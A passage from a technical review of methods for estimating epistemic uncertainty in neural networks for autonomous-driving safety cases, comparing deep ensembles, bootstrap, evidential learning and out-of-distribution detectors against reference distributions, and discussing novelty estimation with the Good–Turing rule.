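4. For each input, calculate the variance across seeds within each dataset and average it over the datasets. This is the procedural part.
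5. Calculate the variance of the dataset means. With few seeds, subtract the seed variance that remains in those means (a fifth of the procedural part if there are five seeds). This leaves the data part.
6. Compare the method's epistemic estimate with each part and with their sum.

For each training-set size in the simulation with a known true curve, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each, for a total of 200 networks. Because they could not draw new datasets for the New York taxi records, they divided the training trips into 100 disjoint subsets of 12,067 observations and trained 5 networks on each, for a total of 500.

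Besides taking computing time, dividing the data means that the reference describes networks trained on 1 per cent of the data, which would normally vary more than networks trained on all of it. The problem is worst for rare cases. If a million street images include only 10 of children, at least 90 of the 100 subsets contain no children, so most of the networks in the reference never train on one. An engineer can use the procedure to test a method on a smaller version of the problem, but should not use the resulting variance in the assurance case for the full network.

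### How eight methods compare with the reference

Jiménez and colleagues reported these average epistemic estimates for the simulation, with the total variance of the reference distribution in the top row:

| Method | 100 points | Share of reference | 500 points | Share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 1 | 0.013 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0.31 |
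| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.23 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.22 | 0.008 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.62 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.013 | 1.0 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 1.9 | 0.009 | 0.69 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 52 | 0.378 | 29 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 103 | 0.487 | 37 |

The paper states that all the methods' estimates fall systematically below the reference, but these averages contradict that. Three methods exceed the reference at 100 points, and two of them still exceed it by a factor of about 30 or more at 500. Jiménez and colleagues note that some Bayesian methods give higher estimates when data are scarce, and attribute this to a failure to learn the underlying relation. That may well be right, but the methods still miss the reference in both directions, so one cannot assume that a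 Bayesian method's estimate is a lower bound on the variance.

Evidential regression's estimate matches the reference at 500 points, probably by coincidence. The estimate quadrupled when the training set grew fivefold, but epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, as the reference did.

The deep ensemble's shortfall is also hard to interpret. Jiménez and colleagues attribute it to the omission of the data part, and they show that the estimates come much closer to the reference once that part is removed from it. But they also find that the procedural part is larger than the data part at almost every test point, so it should make up more than half of the full reference. The ensemble's estimates were only 17 and 31 per cent of it. Part of the remaining gap may come from the training schedule. The reference networks were trained for 500 passes through the data, whereas the ensembles were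 trained for 50, 250 or 500, apparently depending on training set size.

The gap is smaller on the taxi data, where the networks predicted the logarithm of the trip duration. The gaps that Jiménez and colleagues report imply a reference variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 is procedural and 0.0033 comes from the data. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, or 64 per cent of the total. In standard deviations, the ensemble's estimate is about 9 per cent of the trip duration and the reference is about 11 per cent. The ensemble's estimate was below the reference on about 80 per cent of test trips according to the paper's text, or 70 per cent according to a figure caption.

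The Laplace approximation's estimate was a hundred times too high in the simulation, but for the taxi trips it came closest to the reference, with 0.0137. Jiménez and colleagues had set the method's assumed noise to 2 in the simulation and to 0.1 for the taxi trips. A result for the Laplace approximation in general therefore means little, and an engineer has to check the configuration that will run in the car.

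### Evidence that seeds account for most of the variance

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) also finds that ensembles capture only the randomness of training, but it reaches a more favourable conclusion because this randomness accounts for most of the epistemic uncertainty in its experiments.

The method is a version of the *bootstrap*, which imitates new datasets by resampling the one available. Each training example receives a random weight, and the weights add up to one. A network trains on the weighted examples, and the procedure repeats with new weights. The epistemic estimate is again the mutual information between outcome and model.

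Write $\hat p_{b,s}$ for the prediction of the network trained with weights $b$ and seed $s$. The estimate splits into

$$I_b=\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{b,s}[\hat p_{b,s}]\big)-\mathbb{E}_b\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p_{b,s}])\big]}_{\text{resampling}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p_{b,s}])-\mathbb{E}_s[H(\hat p_{b,s})]\big]}_{\text{seeds}}$$

This is the entropy counterpart of the variance split. The deep ensemble's estimate has the same form as the seeds term, except that its members train on the original, unweighted data.

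Jain and Bates tested four classification tasks. For each of three tasks, they trained 650 networks, 25 on the original data and 25 on each of 25 reweighted versions. For ImageNet, where one network took about 8 hours to train, they used 10 instead of 25. They fitted straight lines through the origin to compare the components across test inputs. The last column below combines the two slopes into a rough share of the total.

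| Task | Training examples | Resampling ÷ seeds | Ensemble ÷ seeds | Ensemble ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

The seeds term was larger than the resampling term in every task. When Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 5 per cent of its images, the ratio of resampling to seeds rose only to 0.21. The ensemble ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order as the seeds term, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

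Jain and Bates also prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the model is *well specified*, meaning that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true relation exactly, and that this setting can be identified from the data. They acknowledge that both assumptions can be unrealistic for deep networks.

The proof assumes a well-specified model, which has no approximation error, and takes the limit of unlimited data, where there is no estimation bias either. It also assumes that training comes very close to the best-fitting weights. The seed would then hardly matter, but in the experiments it matters more than anything else. The theorem is therefore a reason to trust the bootstrap in an idealised case where the resampling term dominates. The evidence for deep ensembles comes from the measured slopes.

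### How far the two results conflict

The two groups agree that deep ensembles omit the data part, and both usually find that the procedural part is larger. On the taxi trips, the ensemble captured 64 per cent of the reference variance, within the range of 51 to 88 per cent implied by Jain and Bates's slopes. In the simulation, it captured 17 to 31 per cent, which is below that range.

Some of that difference may come from the measures. Jiménez and colleagues use the variance of a numerical prediction and draw genuinely new datasets in the simulation. Jain and Bates use the mutual information between class probabilities and outcome, and they reweight a single dataset. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability $p$, they show that the mutual information is approximately

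$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

The same scatter in the predicted probability adds about five times as much mutual information at $p=0.95$ as at $p=0.5$, so a share of mutual information averaged over many images is not interchangeable with a share of variance.

For the assurance case, the share on inputs that could cause harm matters more than the average share, and on those inputs the data part can be the whole variance. The earlier network learns a distance correction for children under a penalty of 30, so it applies a fraction $n/(n+30)$ of the full −8.6 metres. A recording campaign that happens to include 5 children gives a correction of −1.2 metres, and one that includes 15 gives −2.9 metres. This simple training problem has only one solution, so training reaches it from every seed and the ensemble's disagreement is zero, even though the other campaign would have changed the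 child's estimated distance by 1.6 metres. Deep networks have many solutions, which is why seeds matter so much for them, but nothing guarantees that networks trained from different seeds will differ in their predictions for children.

Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. This is reasonable where the procedural part of the variance dominates, since averaging removes it. But in the example of the child, a bigger ensemble would remove neither the data part nor the bias, so the engineer needs more images of children.

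### What resampling one dataset can recover

Retraining on resampled data can estimate the missing part of the variance, but only from examples already in the dataset. The standard bootstrap draws as many examples as the dataset contains, with replacement, so each resample omits about 37 per cent of the examples and repeats others. If the dataset contains no children, neither does any resample. If it contains only one or two, resampling changes the weight of those few images but adds no images of other children.

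Resampling also changes the network that the engineer wants to assess. In Jain and Bates's CIFAR-10 experiment, networks were 83 per cent accurate when trained on the original images and 80 per cent accurate when trained on reweighted images. Jain and Bates chose weights that keep every example in use because they expected networks to fit the data better that way. The ratio of variance from resampling to variance from seeds was 0.11 with these weights and 0.24 with the standard bootstrap, so the measured data part of the variance depends heavily on the resampling method.

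In the tests by Jiménez and colleagues, the bootstrap ensemble did no better than the plain one: its estimate was slightly lower in the simulation and almost identical on the taxi trips (0.0082 compared with 0.0083). They note that the bootstrap can only resample examples already in the dataset and is only approximate for small samples. Each of their bootstrap networks was also trained on a sample of only 60 per cent of the training data. Whatever the cause, an engineer cannot assume that an ensemble has captured the data part of the variance because it uses resampling.

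A cheaper approach needs only one trained network. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, approximate the network as a linear function of its weights near their final values. A textbook formula then gives the prediction $\hat y^{(-i)}$ that the network would have made without training example $i$, and the variance estimate is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat y-\hat y^{(-i)}\big)^2$$

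In a one-dimensional simulation, this estimate closely matched the variance across networks retrained on 100 new datasets. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.86 at ranking wrong predictions above right ones, where 0.5 is chance, and a ten-network ensemble scored 0.88. With another type of network, the scores were 0.75 and 0.80. The calculation took minutes, whereas the ensemble could take hours.

Nodet and George also compare this estimate with a simpler one that assumes equal label noise everywhere. They identified groups with randomised labels almost perfectly by looking for a high ratio between the two estimates, with scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two image datasets. The engineer can use the comparison to decide whether to clean the labels or collect more images. But the method starts from one training run, so it omits the procedural part of the variance, and its accuracy depends on the linear approximation.

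### Why evidential learning does not measure either part

Evidential learning trains a network to output a second-order distribution that is supposed to be wide where knowledge is lacking. It does not vary the data or the seed. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that the losses proposed up to that time do not reward a width that matches the actual lack of knowledge.

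Ordinary probabilities can be learned from outcomes, since a network that keeps outputting 0.9 for things that are pedestrians half the time will have a high loss. No training image carries a label for how much the network ought to know. Many evidential losses therefore draw probabilities $\theta$ from the second-order distribution $Q$ and average the ordinary loss over them. With squared error and an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1, this gives

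$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[(\theta-y)^2\big]=(\bar\theta-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta)$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the mean of $Q$. Any spread adds its own variance to the loss, whatever the outcome. If $Q$ is split evenly between 0.6 and 1.0, an actual pedestrian costs 0.08. A spike at 0.8 costs 0.04. Training therefore favours a spike, whether there are ten examples or ten million. Bengs and colleagues prove the same for every convex loss, including the usual logarithmic one.

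Other evidential losses score only the averaged prediction. For a coin's probability of heads, a distribution concentrated at 0.5 and a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 have the same average, so such a loss cannot distinguish certainty that the coin is fair from complete ignorance of its bias.

To prevent the collapse to a spike, developers add a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for departing from a uniform distribution. The width then depends on $\lambda$. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived the distribution that several widely used losses aim at. For classification with a uniform prior it is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with parameters

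$$\alpha_k=1+\frac{p(k\mid x)}{\lambda}$$

for each class $k$. The formula does not contain the number of training examples. With $\lambda=0.01$, the ideal network behaves as if it had observed 100 examples of every input. If the true probability of a pedestrian is 0.9, the second-order distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.03 for common and rare kinds of image alike.

Bengs and colleagues use ten tosses of a fair coin to show how arbitrary the choice of $\lambda$ can be. On a scale from 0 for a distribution concentrated at a single point to 9.97 for a uniform one, the average entropy of the fitted distribution was 0 with $\lambda=10^{-5}$, 7.4 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 9.96 with $\lambda=10$. For the larger values of $\lambda$, the entropy fell as the number of tosses grew, which seems to conflict with their conclusion that uncertainty does not decrease with more data. That conclusion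 does follow for the loss they define, because it adds the penalty for every training example instead of once for the whole dataset.

Jürgens and colleagues extended the criticism to regression and counts by comparing evidential methods with a reference distribution. They conclude that the estimates can at most show that one input is more uncertain than another, and that the size of the number has no fixed interpretation. This is compatible with the fact that evidential methods often do well at spotting unfamiliar inputs, since that task needs only a ranking.

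The 2022 proof left open whether some other loss could work. According to Shen and colleagues, a follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), gave theoretical reasons to doubt it. Shen and colleagues instead train networks on bootstrapped data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This ties the evidential network's width to an actual spread, but it loses the low-computation training that made the method attractive, and it has the same limits as the bootstrap.

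Others accept the criticism and keep the method as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) combines the penalty with early stopping, so that training ends before the distribution collapses, and treats the result as a proxy for uncertainty. New versions continue to appear, including *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) and *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026). An engineer who wants to use the size of the estimates from any of these methods, and not only their ranking, should first compare the estimates with a reference distribution.

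### Which sources each method captures

None of these methods measures model bias or varies the conditions of use, so the table covers only the two parts of the variance. "In principle" means the method targets that part, but the result depends on the method's assumptions and settings.

| Method | What it varies | Procedural part | Data part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | Datasets and seeds | Yes | Yes, for the dataset size tested |
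| Deep ensemble | Seeds | Yes | No |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Resampled data and seeds | Yes | In principle, within the examples available |
| Jain and Bates's bootstrap | Example weights and seeds, reported separately | Yes | In principle, within the examples available |
| Nodet and George's estimator | Omitted training examples, by calculation | No | In principle, if the linear approximation holds |
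| Monte Carlo dropout | Active parts of one trained network | Not directly | In principle, as a rough Bayesian approximation |
| Variational inference, Laplace approximation | Weights, usually around one solution | No | In principle, given the prior and the approximation |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Weights, sampled more widely | Not directly | In principle, given the prior and enough sampling |
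| Gaussian process | Functions that fit the data | No | In principle, given the prior |
| Evidential learning | Nothing; one network outputs the spread | No | No; the penalty largely sets the width |

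## Dealing with inputs and situations unlike the training data

All the datasets behind a reference distribution come from the same source, so even a perfect estimate of the variance describes only conditions like those in the recordings. The car may drive in fog, in another country, or near an object absent from the recordings. All three are forms of distributional uncertainty, but the engineer needs different evidence to detect each one.

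### Three kinds of shift

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines the main kinds of shift in terms of $p(x)$, how often each image occurs, and $p(y\mid x)$, the relation between an image and the true outcome.

In a *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ does not. For example, fog changes how a pedestrian looks in an image, but not the fact that it is a pedestrian or how far away they are. The network makes mistakes because it was trained on few foggy images.

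In a *concept shift*, $p(y\mid x)$ changes but $p(x)$ does not. Suppose a country lowers the speed limit implied by its town-entry sign from 50 to 30 km/h. The camera images stay the same, but a component that outputs the limit is now wrong in every town. Something similar happens if a manufacturer trains the pedestrian component where adults average 171.5 cm in height and sells the car where they average 160 cm. When the component estimates a distance of 20 metres, the person is on average only 18.7 metres away.

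The third case is an object the model has no category for, such as a mattress in the road. Many researchers call this a *semantic shift*, although Hodge and colleagues also use that term for concept shift.

No measure that uses only the inputs can detect a pure concept shift. Let $s(x)$ be any score calculated from the image, such as the disagreement of an ensemble, and suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. The alarm rate is

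$$\Pr(\text{alarm})=\int \mathbf{1}[s(x)>t]\;p(x)\,dx$$

The true outcome $y$ does not appear in this formula, so if $p(x)$ stays the same, the alarm rate does too, for every score and every threshold. The engineer needs measured outcomes to detect the change, such as lidar distances for a sample of the pedestrians. In practice, a detector might react to the new country's different buildings and number plates, but people's heights would not be the cause of the alarm.

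Haußmann and colleagues count domain shift as part of epistemic uncertainty and measure it as the distance between $p(y\mid x)$ in training and $p(y\mid x)$ in use. That distance is zero for the pedestrian in fog, because the relation between $x$ and $y$ has not changed, even though the network never learned it. They add that whether an uncertainty estimate rises under a shift depends on the method, because most methods are calibrated only for data from the training source.

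### Where a road sign can fall

Hodge and colleagues draw a map to separate these problems. The largest region, $W$, is everything the system could encounter in the world. The operational design domain, $C$, lies inside $W$. $M$ is the part of $C$ that the model has learned, and it contains gaps, $B$, where the model fails because of its structure or training. Their three examples concern a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe, and the first row of the table adds an ordinary case.

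| Region | Road sign | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In $M$, outside the gaps | A common stop sign | Nothing |
| In a gap $B$ | A sign the model failed to learn because engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score | Training |
| In $C$, outside $M$ | A rare European sign with only a few training images | Data collection |
| In $W$, outside $C$ | A Chinese sign | The car is outside its specified conditions |

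"Out of distribution" can therefore mean outside the training data or outside the operational design domain. The difference matters for the assurance case because its top claim covers the rare European sign but not the Chinese one.

A detector that compares new images with the training images might flag the rare sign. It is less likely to flag a sign in a gap, because that sign can look just like the training data. Hodge and colleagues note that a separate detector wrapped around the model can be designed to recognise such inputs, though someone first has to find examples of the errors. Leaving the operational design domain also doesn't always change the image. If the safety case covers speeds up to 50 km/h and the car is doing 60, the speedometer detects this better than any analysis of the camera image.

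### How out-of-distribution detectors work

An *out-of-distribution detector* calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Common detectors get the score from one of three sources.

Output-based detectors use the network's predictions. The simplest raises an alarm when the largest class probability, $\max_c p(y=c\mid x)$, is low. Others use the entropy of the probabilities, or an "energy" computed from the raw class scores that the network converts to probabilities.

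Distance-based detectors use *features*, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from the image. The Mahalanobis detector stores the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features usually vary. Its score for an image with features $e(x)$ is

$$\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives a deviation more weight where the data vary less. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 units adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 16 in the second. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the closest training images.

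Density-based detectors fit a probability distribution to the training features and flag inputs whose features fall where the density is low. The distribution may be a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, or a normalising flow, which is a network that transforms the features to follow a standard Gaussian through reversible steps.

Researchers usually report two results. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The other result, called the miss rate below, is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. Random guessing gives a miss rate of 95 per cent. At this threshold, even a detector with a miss rate of zero flags 5 per cent of familiar images, which at ten images a second means a false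 alarm every two seconds on average.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that adjusting the score cannot fix out-of-distribution detectors that rely on a network trained only on familiar classes. Output-based detectors test whether the network is unsure which familiar label to assign, and distance-based detectors test whether the features are unusual, but neither tests whether the image comes from a different distribution.

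A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given images of dogs. Nothing in its training rewarded it for telling cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. A Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537.

Output-based detectors can mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones and can also miss unfamiliar images. Some familiar images are ambiguous because they contain objects from several classes, and the detectors could barely distinguish these from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The detectors miss unfamiliar images because networks are often confident about them. Across 14 networks trained on the ImageNet photographs, the detectors missed over 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average.

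Li and colleagues also measured how much of the failure a better distance measure could correct. They trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to learn from. Even this classifier made errors on difficult test sets, and no detector using those features could avoid them. When they kept only the most useful feature directions for each test set, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images hurt with others, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing what the car will encounter.

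The argument about epistemic uncertainty applies directly to deep ensembles and Bayesian networks. As a network trains on more familiar data, its weights become better determined and its epistemic uncertainty estimate shrinks, even for unfamiliar images. In the limit, the estimate would be zero everywhere, although unfamiliar objects would still exist. In a small experiment with a Bayesian final layer and three classes, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the training set grew. The limit assumes that the data determine the weights completely. In deep networks, some disagreement about unfamiliar images may remain, though it may be too small to trigger an alarm.

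Density models don't depend on class labels, but they supply only the denominator of the ratio a detector needs, $p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})/p(x)$. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with familiar data from a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The exact density of the familiar data ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks larger values as more unusual and achieves 0.92, because the unfamiliar data happen to lie to the right.

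Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system later meets. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else" examples recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a case where unfamiliar inputs differ each time.

Some reported failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to a supposedly unfamiliar class that was in the training data. Removing the class and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. But in 19 settings without this fault, a classifier with access to the answers could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without that access did as well.

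A score that does not measure whether an input is unlike the training data can still be useful if it rises when the model makes errors. An engineer does not need an alarm for a foggy image in which the component locates the pedestrian correctly. Li and colleagues similarly say that many applications should aim to handle mild covariate shifts well instead of flagging them. Their objection to such scores is most serious for new kinds of object, which the network cannot label correctly.

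### How detectors perform on driving scenes

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors on street images. The familiar images came from Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. The standard detectors used a network trained to label every pixel of those scenes. Their own detector fitted a normalising flow to features from Grounding DINO, a large vision model trained on much broader data. These are the miss rates in per cent:

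| Detector | Type | Real lost cargo | Synthetic objects | Synthetic dense fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Output | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Entropy | Output | 88 | 86 | 90 | 86 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance | 78 | 91 | 88 | 94 |
| Flow on Grounding DINO features | Density | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The output-based detectors performed close to random guessing. They may have been at a disadvantage because they were designed for networks that give one label to a whole image. The flow did far better, which suggests that broad training removes part of the problem Li and colleagues describe. On real images, its miss rate was 2 per cent at night and 4 per cent in snow, but 35 per cent in rain. The synthetic rain put drops on the lens, while the real images mostly had rain in the scene, so an assessor should be wary of results from synthetic weather.

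The flow's alarms were somewhat related to the network's errors. When Keser and colleagues discarded the three quarters of Indian street images least like Cityscapes, a pixel-labelling network's average overlap with the correct labels rose from 43.6 to 49.4 per cent. But a car that rejected three quarters of its images would hardly be usable, and the network still made many errors on the remaining images.

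Results are worse for locating an unknown object within a scene than for flagging the whole image. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 real driving scenes in clear weather, cloud, rain and snow and at night, with obstacles such as ladders, office chairs and shopping carts. Their detectors had to decide whether each lidar point belonged to an unknown object. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.917, but with its threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the unknown points, it also flagged 33 per cent of the known ones.

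The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of score. One score had an AUROC of 0.898 with one network and 0.507 with another. Even the first combination was unusable at the threshold Yan and colleagues set on validation data to catch 95 per cent of unknown points. False alarms replaced so many correct labels that the average overlap for known classes fell from 29.6 to 8.4 per cent, and for pedestrians it was zero. An engineer therefore has to test the exact combination of score, network and threshold that will run in the car, and check how false alarms affect pedestrian detection.

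*ClimaOoD* (2025) found that all four road-anomaly methods it tested performed worse in bad weather than in clear conditions. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) studied a component that predicts the paths of other road users, and raised the AUROC for detecting new cities and weather from 0.57 to 0.71, which is still far from reliable.

Benchmarks can also make detection look easier than it is. Unfamiliar images often come from a different collection than the familiar ones, so a detector may pick up on differences in photographic style. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by finding 655 images in ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. No combination of network and detector they tested had a miss rate below 51 per cent.

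A detector's score gives little indication of what caused an alarm. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but gave heavily overlapping scores to different kinds of unfamiliar image. The alarm may be enough to make the car slow down, but the engineer still has to inspect the image to learn whether fog or a mattress caused it.

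### Ontological uncertainty

If a classifier must divide its probability among pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and background, the four numbers add up to 1 even when the image shows a mattress. This is a limit of the model itself. More images of pedestrians and cyclists will make the division more accurate, but they will not create a category for the mattress.

Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call this *ontological uncertainty*, meaning that the model completely leaves out some relevant aspect of the system. They imagine astronomers who know of two planets. Uncertainty about the planets' exact masses is epistemic, and each new observation reduces it. But if an unknown third planet makes the two move in a way that contradicts every prediction, better estimates of their masses will not help, and the astronomers have to change the model.

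Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and suggest as a rule of thumb that the first concerns a model's accuracy and the second its correctness. Many authors would count both as epistemic, since more knowledge reduces either. The distinction is still useful to a safety engineer because epistemic uncertainty is usually estimated by comparing models that all have the same list of categories.

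They adapt four responses from the engineering of dependable systems:

| Response | What it means | For the pedestrian component |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Avoid the uncertain situation or keep the system simple | Exclude streets closed for carnivals from the operational design domain |
| Removal | Find and correct gaps, during design or in use | Record objects that fit no category and add categories for them |
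| Tolerance | Build a system that copes with what remains | Brake for any solid obstacle that the lidar detects, whatever its label |
| Forecasting | Estimate how much remains | Estimate how often the car will meet something new |

Gansch and Adee would use prevention first, because it makes the other measures unnecessary where it succeeds. They think tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build only limited knowledge into a system, and that field observation suits this kind of uncertainty better. Their argument is convincing for an epistemic estimate or any other component that depends on the known categories, but less so for a lidar that measures a solid surface ahead, which can trigger the brakes without a category for the mattress. Such a system would still fail on an unknown thing that the lidar cannot measure.

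### Estimating how often something new will appear

Forecasting seems to require knowledge of things nobody has observed, but a simple count gives an estimate. Suppose the engineer logs $n$ encounters, assigns each to a type, and finds that $f_1$ types occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing rule* estimates the probability that the next encounter will be of an unseen type as

$$\hat P_{\text{unseen}}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

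If 14 of 2,000 encounters are of types that occur only once, the estimate is $14/2000=0.7$ per cent, or about 7 in the next 1,000 encounters.

To see why, the engineer can remove one encounter at random and check whether its type appears among the other 1,999. It is absent only if the encounter is one of the 14, so the chance of removing something "new" is exactly 14 in 2,000. This calculation describes a log of 1,999 encounters instead of 2,000, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most $1/n$, or 0.05 percentage points. Random variation in the count of 14 causes a larger error, with a standard error of at least $\sqrt{14}/2000$, about 0.19 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 0.4 or 1 per cent.

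The rule assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones come from the same distribution as the log, so an estimate from a summer log does not apply to winter. Repeats within one drive can also make the estimate too low. For example, if the car passes the same stilt walker three times in an afternoon, that type no longer counts as a singleton. Using drives as the unit and counting each type once per drive would reduce this problem. The mix of conditions in the operational domain is also uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) assumes that engineers can only infer the true distribution from limited data, so it gives a range for how representative a set of test scenarios is.

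The estimate also depends on how the engineer defines the types. If every person is a "pedestrian", the stilt walker no longer counts as a separate type. If the engineer distinguishes people by clothing, posture and lighting, almost every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. The types should separate situations that the component might handle differently, and the engineer should define them before counting.

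In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from types with no examples to types with fewer than some minimum number. They tested it on movement data from wearable sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, not on driving. When the types were finely divided, about 95 per cent of the probability in both lay in types with fewer than five examples. However, they used the logged frequencies as probabilities, which gives every unseen type a probability of zero. The 95 per cent is therefore the share of the log in types with one to four examples, and it leaves out the probability of unseen types, which the Good–Turing rule estimates.

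They also split a model's accuracy into a part for well-covered types and a part for the rest. If unseen types make up 0.7 per cent of encounters, the figure from the car's log, a component that is right in 99 per cent of familiar encounters and wrong in every unseen one would have an overall accuracy of 98.3 per cent. The drop is barely noticeable, but unseen types alone would cause 7 failures in every 1,000 encounters.

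Researchers in automated driving have studied the related question of when a log contains every type of scenario. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many random draws it takes to complete a set. With 100 equally common types, it takes an average of 519 encounters to see them all. If one type makes up 1 in 100,000 encounters, the average is at least 100,000.

Rare types may be so numerous that the search never comes close to finishing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown hazards before release may then be too expensive, even with the repeated search for triggering events that the safety standard ISO 21448 describes. A Good–Turing estimate that hardly falls as the log grows is a sign of this situation. The engineer can then narrow the operational design domain or add protection that does not depend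 on recognising the object.

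## Testing the estimate and deciding how to read it

An engineer can count how often new types of object appear in a driving log, but cannot measure epistemic uncertainty this way. For a single image, epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the network's prediction and the true distribution of outcomes, and the log contains only one outcome per image. If the network gives a shape a 0.8 probability of being a pedestrian and the shape turns out to be one, the true probability could have been 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. The engineer cannot estimate it by averaging over repeated outcomes, because the same image will not occur again.

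### Tests that stand in for a direct measurement

Researchers instead check whether the estimate helps with some task. In *selective prediction*, the model declines to answer on the inputs with the highest estimates, and the tester checks whether errors are rarer among the rest. Jiménez and colleagues object that this task depends on total uncertainty, not the epistemic part alone. When every network gives blurred shapes at dusk a probability of 0.5, about half the answers will be wrong, but the epistemic estimate is zero. On such images, a perfect epistemic estimate would do worse than one that wrongly includes some aleatoric uncertainty.

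*Active learning* uses the estimate to choose which images people should label next. The tester retrains the model on the chosen images and compares it with a model trained on randomly chosen ones. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that a score can do better on this test and still be the worse estimate. In their experiments, choosing images by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy, although total entropy was usually closer to the amount by which the model's uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that mutual information works well here because active learning adds only a few labels at a time, so the short-run gain in knowledge about the weights matters more than the long-run reduction in uncertainty.

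The third common test is detection of unfamiliar inputs. Its result depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks, and Li and colleagues argue that the scores measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar.

These tests also fail to separate epistemic from aleatoric estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a benchmark in which the two estimates ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. The two also did about equally well at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement among human labellers.

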